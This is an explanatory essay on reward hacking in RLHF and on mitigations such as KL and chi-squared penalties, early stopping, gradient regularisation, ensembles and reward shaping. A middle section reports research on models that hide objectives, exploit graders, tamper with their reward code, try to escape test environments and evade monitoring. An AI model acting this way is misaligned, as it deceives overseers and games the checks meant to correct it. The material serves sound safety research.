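Razin and colleagues' comparison of reward models gives a rough measure of how much less accurate a reward model is on unfamiliar replies. Training a reward model only on other models' replies lowered its accuracy on pairs of the learner's replies by about 7 percentage points.

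Further from the training data, a higher score can go with a worse output. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues deliberately trained learners well past the point where training helped. Eventually, people preferred the summaries that the reward model scored lower. Some of the high-scoring summaries were garbled strings of complaints that ended in a crude plea to change some policy. The human comparisons contained little or no text like this, so labellers had rarely, if ever, marked it down. Lambert mentions a similar exploit in which a learner repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores.

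The strangest outputs are often the easiest exploits to catch. Anyone who reads a few samples before the model is released will notice gibberish like this, but a flattering or persuasive reply may please the person checking it.

### A learner that knows what reward models like

In all these cases the learner found the reward model's flaws by trial and error. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic instead built a model that had information about such flaws beforehand.

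1. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on synthetic documents that presented these biases as research findings.
2. They trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and left the other five out of this stage.
3. They trained it not to reveal its objective when asked.

The model also exhibited the five remaining biases. It seems to have learned a general rule, to do whatever reward models reward, and applied it to biases it had learned about only from the documents. Because those documents described all 52 biases, the result does not show that a learner can infer a bias that is absent from its training data. But real reward-model biases are publicly documented, so the internet text used to train a model may describe many of them.

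Four teams of auditors then had three days to investigate the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret.

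In a follow-up study, the researchers compared eight auditing techniques. One was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training not to disclose its objective had less effect. The audit was easier in one respect than a real one might be, because the training data included documents explaining the biases that the model exploited. If a model learned an objective from reward alone, its training data would contain no such explanation.

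### Whether exploitation spreads to other behaviour

The audited model generalised from exploiting some reward-model biases to exploiting others. A learner might also start to misbehave in ways that no reward encouraged. The main evidence for this comes from coding and other tasks with flawed automatic graders, where a model can get the reward without doing the task.

In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers told a model about ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or in its prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from real production training. In the runs that used documents, scores for misaligned behaviour began to rise on all six evaluations at about the point where the model cheated successfully in more than 2% of episodes. This behaviour included sabotaging code for safety research and cooperating with malicious users, neither of which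 had earned any reward.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the effect in a simple open-source training environment, averaging four or five runs per condition. It also confirmed that telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*, reduces the spread. Fine-tuning the model beforehand on synthetic documents to implant the same belief did not work, even though behavioural tests suggested that the model had accepted the belief.

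In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus on flawed environments (80 of them, according to Xataka) and called the result Hacker-Opus. In simulations, it tried to escape from a closed test environment, attack other systems, alter its own reward function and evade monitoring. Qi and colleagues report that the model never made an unauthorised cyberattack before this training. They call reward hacking a plausible cause of similar incidents with real systems.

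According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, however, Hacker-Opus was no worse than the ordinary model outside graded tasks. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and resisted attempts to persuade it to escape onto the internet. It would do such things if the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

The two Anthropic studies used different starting models, tasks and tests, so comparing them can't establish why the misbehaviour spread more widely in 2025. Their results may also be more similar than they look, because the 2025 model's misbehaviour came to depend on context too. After ordinary safety training on chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in tasks where it acted on its own.

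That dependence offers limited protection, because a model that behaves badly only when it expects a grade can mistakenly expect one when no one is grading. Xataka reports that during the February training of Mythos Preview, the model wrote comments to a supposed reviewer even in tasks that were not meant to have one.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates it reported in November 2026 included 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

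Asking a model not to cheat may make little difference. MIRI reports a task on which a model cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the designer probably intended. These percentages could have come from as few as 20 attempts per prompt, so the increase could be chance, but there is no sign that the model had simply misunderstood what people wanted.

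### From flawed graders to learned reward models

If exploiting a grader teaches a model something general about how to behave, exploiting a reward model could too, because the training algorithm is the same.

But cheating on a programming test is a distinct act, and a language model's training data contains plenty of text that calls it cheating, which is not true of adding another paragraph to a reply. The meaning of the act seems to matter, because inoculation prompting, in which the instructions permit the exploit, reduces the spread to other misbehaviour. If so, learning to pad or format replies should lead to little other misbehaviour, while flattery and false claims are a greater concern because they are forms of dishonesty. This is an inference from the grader studies, none of which tested it with a learned reward model.

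In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks it could exploit, beginning with agreeing with a user's political views and moving on to more serious cheating. They then gave it a chance to edit the code that calculated its reward, which it had never been trained to do. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.14%), while a model without the earlier training never did. The series also included direct tampering with a checklist, so training on flattery alone may not have been enough to produce the effect.

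Hacker-Opus's good behaviour outside graded tasks is also less reassuring for chat assistants. A coding task with a visible grader looks different from an ordinary conversation, so a model can learn to cheat in one and not the other. But a chat assistant's reward model scores replies to the same sorts of prompt that users send, so when GPT-4o learned to flatter in training, it had no cue to distinguish real conversations from training.

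## Restraining the learner

A developer who cannot correct a reward model's mistakes can still limit how hard the learner optimises against them. The usual restraint is the KL penalty, which subtracts β times the learner's divergence from the reference policy, so a smaller β allows more optimisation. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, one of which the reward model badly overrates:

| Output | Reference probability | Score | True value |
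| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.39 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 6 | −4 |

The formula for the optimal policy then gives:

| β | Plain | Good | Exploit | KL, in nats | Mean score | Mean true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No optimisation | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 47% | 50% | 3% | 0.05 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 32% | 57% | 11% | 0.27 | 1.79 | 0.71 |
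| 1 | 8% | 38% | 54% | 1.97 | 3.99 | −1.38 |

The good output starts 39 times as likely as the exploit. Training multiplies the exploit's probability relative to the good output's by exp(4/β), which is 2.7 at β = 4, 7.4 at β = 2 and 55 at β = 1. With a strong penalty (large β), most of the probability the plain output loses therefore goes to the good output. True value peaks at 0.86 when β is about 3.6, and the learner is worse than before training when β is below about 2.1. The mean score keeps rising as β falls, so the developer cannot use it to decide where to stop.

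Even the best setting raises the true value by only 0.12, whereas always giving the good output would raise it by 1.26. The penalty applies to any change in the learner's behaviour, including a shift from plain outputs to good ones. Without the exploit, a developer could safely set β to 1 and raise the true value to 1.66.

Lambert says in his book chapter *Over Optimization* that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to get there. Gao and colleagues measured no such benefit. In the three-output example, a higher penalty cannot help in this way, because each KL distance corresponds to a single optimal policy and β only determines which one the learner reaches. Any benefit would have to come from the path the policy takes during training.

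*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) identifies a separate source of error in how training programs estimate the KL penalty from samples and clip extreme values. Clipping would matter most for exploits. If a program caps ln(π/ref) at 2, the penalty on an output stops growing once the output is 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. At β = 1, the exploit is 54 times as likely, well past that point.

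### When no KL penalty is strong enough

A large enough β keeps the exploit rare in this example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso's result on heavy-tailed errors describes a worse case, in which a learner can reach any average score at almost no KL divergence. The condition concerns how quickly very high scores become rare under the reference policy:

```
heavy-tailed:   exp(t·x) · P(score > x)  →  ∞   as x grows, for every t > 0
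```

The chance of a score above x must therefore shrink more slowly than any exponential. The proof constructs a learner that raises this chance to c/x and otherwise behaves as before. Because a fraction c/x of its replies score above x, its average score rises by roughly c or more. Suppose c = 10 and the original chance is 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed. With x = 1,000, the learner raises the chance from one in a billion to 1%, and its KL divergence from the original model is 0.15 nats. With x = 1,000,000, the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the original chance were exp(−x), which is not heavy-tailed, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

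If the reward model's error is heavy-tailed but true quality is light-tailed, a learner that stays close to the reference policy must have nearly the same average quality as that policy, so almost all of its extra score is error.

The theorem shows that such learners exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely grow together, which could still allow quality to improve. They are more worried about runs that cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it at a target. Under such a limit, a learner could raise its score by making its exploits more extreme and its other replies worse.

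They tested whether two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small model built on Pythia 1.4B, meet the condition. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by the chat model Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the small model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings also found none that a learner could exploit without diverging far from Llama. If a learner used the best string in 1% of its replies, its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points, but its divergence from Llama would rise by about 13 nats because Llama would almost never write that string.

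The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it could have missed something. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, though Kwa and colleagues think light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they had to create heavy-tailed rewards artificially for one experiment.

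Light-tailed errors are not enough to make a KL penalty safe, however. The theorem that quality keeps improving as the penalty weakens also requires the errors to be independent of quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model errs only on replies within one standard deviation of average, and its errors there average zero with a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is then more than a million times as likely to come from a mediocre reply with a large error as from an excellent reply. The expected quality never gets much above 1, however high the score.

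Kwa and colleagues believe this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Chi-squared penalties

A different measure of divergence can make rare outputs much more expensive:

```
χ²(policy ‖ reference) = Σ ( policy(y) − reference(y) )² / reference(y)
```

The reward model in the earlier example overrates one in a trillion replies by a million points. If the learner gives those replies once in every thousand attempts, the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is a million. With a chi-squared limit of 1, the learner could give them only about once in a million attempts, which would raise its average score by 1 point instead of 1,000.

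In the optimal policy, the multiplier on an output's probability grows exponentially with its score under a KL penalty, but linearly under a chi-squared penalty, starting from zero at some threshold score. The table compares the two penalties in the three-output example at the same mean score.

| Mean score | Exploit, KL | Exploit, chi-squared | True value, KL | True value, chi-squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
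| 1.21 | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 1.79 | 10.8% | 5.0% | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| 2.29 | 19.2% | 7.1% | 0.37 | 1.57 |
| 3.99 | 53.7% | 49.7% | −1.38 | −0.98 |

The chi-squared penalty does much better here because the exploit is rare and its score is far above the rest. By the last row, the threshold has almost reached the good output's score, so the good output loses its advantage and the exploit takes over despite the penalty.

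*Correlated Proxies* proves that a chi-squared penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward. A short argument shows why. Rescale the score and the true reward so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation there. The score is then ρ times the true reward, plus √(1−ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can move the average error by at most √χ². Therefore, for a positive ρ,

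```
gain in true reward  ≥  [ gain in score − √(1−ρ²) · √χ² ] / ρ
```

In the three-output example, ρ is 0.59. For the chi-squared learner with a mean score of 2.29, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.46 in true value, and the actual gain is 0.83. For the KL learner at β = 2, the bound does not guarantee any gain, and the learner's true value fell slightly.

The bound also suggests how strong the penalty should be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the strength as the score's standard deviation times √(1−ρ²). The strength is therefore 0.44 standard deviations when the correlation ρ is 0.9, and 0.95 standard deviations when ρ is 0.3. A developer needs some true labels to estimate ρ, but only for outputs of the reference policy, which people may already have judged.

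*Correlated Proxies* applies its penalty to the *occupancy measure*, which records how often the learner takes each action in each situation. A penalty on action probabilities alone can miss important changes, because a robot that turns left instead of right at one doorway has changed a single choice but may spend the rest of the episode in a different room. Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure exactly in a large environment, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used it to estimate the divergence. In all the environments they tested, penalising occupancy gave a higher true reward than penalising action probabilities. Chi-squared penalties often beat KL penalties and were less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

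For language models, Zhang and colleagues study a family of penalties based on the Rényi divergence. At order 2, the divergence is ln(1 + χ²), and they credit the corresponding training method, χ²-preference optimisation, to Huang and colleagues (2025). Higher orders further limit the effect of extreme scores. At order 3, an output's multiplier grows only with the square root of the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold.

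They proved that for a wide class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how high the average score can rise. The same holds for best-of-n sampling. If the chance of a score above x is exp(−√x), the best of n replies scores roughly (ln n)², or about 48 for a thousand replies and 190 for a million. In their experiments, which included deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher-order penalties kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the true reward improves.

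### Stopping early

A developer can also restrain the learner by stopping training early, since training normally approaches its optimum gradually. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a geometric rule for when to stop. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward function then has a fixed direction in which it rises fastest, and the angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree.

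At first the learner moves straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is below 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the learner reaches a boundary, for instance because it has already stopped taking some action and cannot take it any less. It then has to slide along the boundary, at some angle φ to the proxy's direction. In the worst case the true reward lies on the other side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ from the learner's path. The true reward is certain to rise only if this sum is below 90°, which means that cos φ must exceed sin θ. Since cos φ is also the proxy gain per unit of distance, as a share of its maximum, the developer can measure it:

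```
stop when   (gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved)  <  sin θ · (largest possible gain per unit distance)
```

If the developer believes that θ is at most 30°, training should stop once each unit of movement gains less than half the maximum.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 situations. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but the learner missed out on an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because the rule stops training as soon as *any* true reward within the angle could fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. If the developer underestimates the angle, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

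The rule also doesn't account for how rare an exploit is. In the three-output example, the angle between the score and the true value is 142° because the exploit counts as much as either common output. By this rule, no amount of training is safe in the worst case, although a little training does help in this example. The correlation of 0.59 in the chi-squared bound is more encouraging because it weights each output by its reference probability.

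Nobody can compute these angles exactly for a large language model. A developer can instead save copies of the learner during training and keep the one that a separate judge rates highest. This method doesn't require a theory of the reward model's errors, but it is only as reliable as the judge.

### Staying close to the labelled examples

KL and chi-squared penalties apply even when the learner shifts from plain outputs to good ones, where the reward model is reliable. In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed behaviour-supported regularisation, which instead penalises choices outside the behaviour in the training data. In the three-output example, a rule against outputs with a reference probability below 2% would exclude the exploit. The learner could then give the good output every time, for a true value of 2.

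Such a rule is harder to apply to long replies, because almost all of them look rare. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A developer can apply the limit to individual tokens instead, but this works better against gibberish than against flattery or padding, which consist of ordinary tokens.

Another option, which Liu and colleagues studied in 2024, is to add a second loss that keeps the learner producing demonstrations or preferred answers:

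```
objective = expected score − β · KL + c · average of ln policy(demonstrated output)
```

If the demonstration for the three-output prompt is the good output, with β = 1 and c = 1, the optimal policy gives the good output 72% of the time and the exploit 25%. The mean true value is 0.44, compared with −1.38 without the added loss. The logarithm makes the restraint strongest when the good output is about to disappear, since a drop in its probability from 2% to 1% adds as much to the loss as a drop from 80% to 40%.

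The added loss also fixes the weakness of DPO described earlier, that its own loss doesn't constrain replies outside the compared pairs. If judges split evenly between two replies, the added loss averages −ln 0.5 = 0.69 for a learner that gives each reply 50% of the time, and −ln 0.05 = 3.00 for one that gives each only 5% of the time and other replies the remaining 90%.

Unlabelled prompts have no demonstrations or preferred answers on which to compute the loss. The loss can affect the model's behaviour on these prompts only indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for labelled and unlabelled prompts, so it may not correct an exploit that occurs only on a new kind of prompt. OpenAI added a similar term, computed on pretraining text, when training InstructGPT, but did so to prevent the model from getting worse at standard language tests.

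### Gradient regularisation

The restraints so far keep the learner near a reference policy or set of examples. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which measures how sharply the expected score changes with the learner's weights. This discourages the learner from moving through regions where the score changes sharply, but doesn't limit how far it can move.

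Suppose a learner with one adjustable weight can climb either of two hills. One rises 1 point per unit for 4 units, and the other rises 10 points per unit for half a unit, so the second is higher, at 5 points against 4. If the penalty is 0.06 times the squared slope, it is 0.06 points on the gentle hill and 6 on the steep one, which is more than the learner could gain by climbing it. The slope is zero at the top of both hills, so the penalty doesn't lower the steep peak, but a learner that improves by small steps is unlikely to reach it.

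The argument that gentle hills are safer has three steps:

1. Where the score is flat, small changes in the weights barely change it, so training that penalises steep slopes tends to settle there.
2. Small changes in the weights produce slightly different outputs, so at a flat maximum similar outputs have similar scores.
3. If true quality changes gradually from one output to a similar one, then an abrupt jump in the score between them must be an error.

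For the third step, we can calculate a lower bound on the increase in the reward model's loss. Suppose the true rewards of two similar outputs differ by at most 0.5, so that people prefer either one at most 62% of the time. If the reward model's scores differ by more than 3, it predicts a preference of over 95%. This adds at least 2 × (0.953 − 0.622)² = 0.22 to its expected Bradley–Terry loss on that pair.

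The proof assumes continuous outputs with normally distributed noise, and a score that varies smoothly. Text, however, is discrete and has no obvious measure of similarity. Its true quality doesn't always vary smoothly either, since changing one digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge these differences and rely on experiments to address them.

Calculating the penalty's gradient exactly would be expensive, so the algorithm estimates it by computing the ordinary gradient twice:

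1. The learner writes several replies to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The program computes the gradient g₁ of the usual training loss.
2. The program temporarily moves the weights by ε · g₁, with ε = 0.001. This is a tiny step in the wrong direction, towards a higher loss.
3. It computes the gradient g₂ there, using the same replies and scores.
4. It restores the original weights and updates them against the combined gradient, g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁) / ε.

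The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the loss has a slope of −2 at the current weight and −1.98 a step of 0.001 back, so the loss is getting steeper. With γ = 0.01, the combined gradient is −2 + 0.01 × 0.02 / 0.001 = −1.8, and the learner takes a smaller step than it would without the penalty. If the slope a step back were −2.02, the loss would be levelling off, the combined gradient would be −2.2, and the learner would take a larger step.

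### Results against a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues used a form of GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions. They tuned the strength of each restraint separately and stopped each run early. The table shows how often a judge preferred the learner's reply to a reference reply.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
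| No restraint | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, had also supplied the comparisons for training the reward models. The results therefore show how well each learner matched GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences, but not whether people would share them. For the 1.5B model, the researchers repeated the whole process with three reward models, and gradient regularisation had the clearest advantage with the weaker ones.

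A mathematics experiment gives stronger evidence because it measured correctness independently. The learners answered school word problems from GSM8K, and a small language model with access to the correct answers graded their responses. The researchers then checked the responses by rule. A second set of runs used that rule as the reward.

| Training | 0.5B, model as grader | 1.5B, model as grader | 0.5B, rule as reward | 1.5B, rule as reward |
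| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a restraint, the larger learner's accuracy fell to 1.9% under the model grader. Unrestrained learners had learned to exploit the grader with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. In a run with the smaller learner, the gradient grew just as the exploitation began, which fits the theory and could serve as a warning. But the researchers did not tune the penalties for this experiment, so a better choice of β might have narrowed the gap.

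They also tested a less direct method, Reference Resets, which keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference policy with the current learner. It needs many more training steps. On summaries of Reddit posts, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate, measured with the gold reward model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. With the largest Qwen model in that test, resets made no real difference (82.5% without and 82.0% with).

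In theory, resets offer no extra protection, because if every round reaches its optimum, four rounds at β = 4 give the same policy as one at β = 1. In the three-output example, that policy has a true value of −1.38. But in the Reddit experiment, no constant β did as well as the resets. Ackermann and colleagues think this is because long training within each round leads the learner to flatter regions. In one run, the gradient and the reward model's loss on the learner's outputs did fall together after the score had levelled off.

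Gradient regularisation itself adds little computing time. In one set-up it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

The main weakness of Ackermann and colleagues' method is reward errors that form a gentle slope. If a reward model adds a small amount for every extra word, the learner can steadily increase its reward by writing longer, worse replies, with no sharp peak for the method to avoid. Flattery could have the same effect. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could even encourage exploitation if a wrong answer sits on a broad, flat maximum, though they did not see this happen.

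### What a restraint gives up

Every restraint blocks some real improvement along with the exploits, but different restraints block different kinds.

| Restraint | What the developer has to choose or know | Improvement it blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty | β | Large shifts of any kind, even from plain outputs to good ones |
| Chi-squared penalty | Its strength, ideally from the proxy's correlation with true reward | Good outputs that the reference policy rarely gives |
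| Early stopping | A trusted judge, or a limit on the proxy's error | Whatever the learner would have learned later |
| Behaviour-supported regularisation | Which outputs the data covers | Good outputs unlike any in the data |
| Added loss on demonstrations | Good examples on relevant prompts | Outputs better than the demonstrations |
| Gradient regularisation | γ and ε | Genuine gains that depend on small, exact changes |

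A KL penalty can reduce accuracy when the reward is hard to exploit. In the mathematics experiment, with the rule as the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller learner's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, while Kimi K2's developers kept it.

The choice is harder with a learned reward model, because a rare output with a high score might really be good. Suppose the third output in the example were worth its score of 6. A β of 4 would then yield a true value of 1.21, while a learner with no penalty could reach 6. The KL and chi-squared penalties would be the same whether the output was good or merely exploited the reward model, because they depend only on scores and probabilities, which are identical in the two cases.

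A developer can tell the two apart by having people judge a sample of the learner's outputs. At β = 2, the exploit makes up 11% of outputs, so a sample of 30 has a 97% chance of containing at least one instance of it. At β = 4, that chance falls to 65%.

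## Making the reward model harder to exploit

Constraints on the learner do not distinguish a rare good output from an exploit that receives the same score. Developers could separate the two by changing the scores, if they can identify where the reward model is unreliable and lower its scores there.

One sign of unreliability is disagreement. Developers can train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, forming an *ensemble*, and combine their scores. Suppose three such models score three replies to one prompt:

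| Reply | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Fools one model | 0.5, 1.0, 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Fools all three | 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.10 |

The mean dilutes the single model's error but still ranks that reply above the good one. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank it last. No rule helps with the reply that all three models overrate, because the scores contain no sign of the error.

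Taking the minimum or the variance of the models' scores also requires the models to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry rule does not provide. If one model added 10 to every score on a prompt, the minimum would never come from that model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fixed this by adding a small penalty on the square of each pair's summed scores, which pulls every model's scores towards zero.

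### Two tests of ensembles

Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They used a gold model to supply the training labels and measure the results. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

With best-of-n, taking the minimum score across the ensemble or penalising the variance between scores prevented over-optimisation. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when some labels were flipped. Taking the plain mean still led to over-optimisation with these noisy labels. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01). A single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. An ensemble of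 four or five models was usually enough.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out examples, accuracy within each set of 25 had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue.

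Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single large reward model beat the original learner 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the separately pretrained ensembles also had the least over-optimisation, though the measured amount was higher with a judge that had not been trained on the preference data than with one that had.

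The researchers then looked for exploits that the ensembles had not prevented, and found five. About 8% of replies in the dialogue data were lists, compared with roughly 50% after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the model was rewarded for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

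Disagreement between reward models may not reveal an error if they all extrapolate the same mistake. Suppose five reward models have learned to add between 0.0018 and 0.0022 points per word, in equal steps. For a reply with 1,000 words of padding, the bonuses for that padding run from 1.8 to 2.2, with a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.02. A variance penalty with a coefficient of 0.5 removes only 0.01 points from the mean bonus.

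The two experiments differ in training length as well as labels. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each learner roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues stopped most PPO runs after 3,000 steps, so some of their learners may not have trained long enough to exploit the shared errors.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble of large models takes a lot of memory. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several ways to reduce this, including using one network with several output layers, training small additions called LoRA adapters, and averaging several models' weights into one model. It cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) still found that one network with three output layers reduced over-optimisation compared with ordinary PPO, using a 1.3-billion-parameter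 proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Even separately fine-tuned models have many errors in common, so output layers on one shared network probably have more.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. Its last layer turns each reply into a list of numbers, the embedding e, and a final set of weights turns the embedding into a score. Their method, AdvPO, measures how well the training data covers a new reply's embedding:

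```
uncertainty = b · √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e )

M = λI + sum of e eᵀ over all replies in the training comparisons
```

Here b sets the scale, and λ is a small constant that makes M invertible. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, λ is 1, and the training data contains 99 replies with the embedding (1, 0) and three with (0, 1). M then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. A new reply at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, one at (0, 1) has 0.5b, and one at (0, 10) has 5b. Unlike disagreement in an ensemble, this measure always grows as an embedding moves further from the origin in the same direction.

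AdvPO also uses a single set of final weights for all replies instead of penalising each reply separately. Within the range consistent with the data, it looks for the weights that make the learner's average reply score worst relative to a set of acceptable reference replies, then trains the learner to do well under those weights. Separate penalties would lower the scores of two replies with embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0), even though any change in the final weights that lowers one score raises the other.

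The theory assumes an infinitely wide network whose embeddings already contain the information needed to predict the true reward. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that methods of this kind account for the limited number of comparisons but not for flaws in the pretrained representation. If a flattering reply and a sound one have nearly the same embedding, the method assigns them nearly the same uncertainty.

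In tests with a gold model, AdvPO's uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened, and it tracked that gap better than an ensemble of three smaller models. Zhang and colleagues then trained learners on real human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare their replies. On Reddit summaries, AdvPO beat PPO in 75% of comparisons and lost in 18%. Against a version of PPO that also used the reference replies, it won 55% and lost 39%, so much of its advantage came from the references, which were good summaries. On dialogue, where the references varied in quality, AdvPO won 31% of comparisons with PPO and lost 20%.

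### Bounding the score

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and change how much its highest scores count. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose passing the score through a curve that rises quickly at first and then flattens:

```
reward = σ( score of the learner's reply − score of a reference reply )
```

The reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that the learner's reply beats the reference. If the reference scores 1, raising a reply's score from 1 to 2 increases the reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 10 adds less than 0.05.

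With the plain output as the reference, the plain, good and exploitative outputs from the discussion of KL penalties now score 0.50, 0.88 and 0.998, so the exploit's lead over the good output shrinks from 4 points to 0.12. With β = 0.12, the optimal policy gives the good output 88% of the time and the exploit 6%, for a mean true value of 1.53, compared with at most 0.86 with unbounded scores. The curve doesn't change the order of the scores, however, so the exploit still becomes the most common output if the penalty is weak enough. At β = 0.05, it makes up 21% of outputs and the mean true value falls to 0.74.

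Fu and colleagues compared their method with seven others, using PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. The table shows most of the results after one pass through the data. The win rate is how often DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for length.

| Change to the score | Win rate | Average length, relative to the start |
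| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Separate output for length, discarded before use (ODIN) | 0.0% | 4.1 |
| Weights of several reward models averaged (WARM) | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference | 70.8% | 1.3 |

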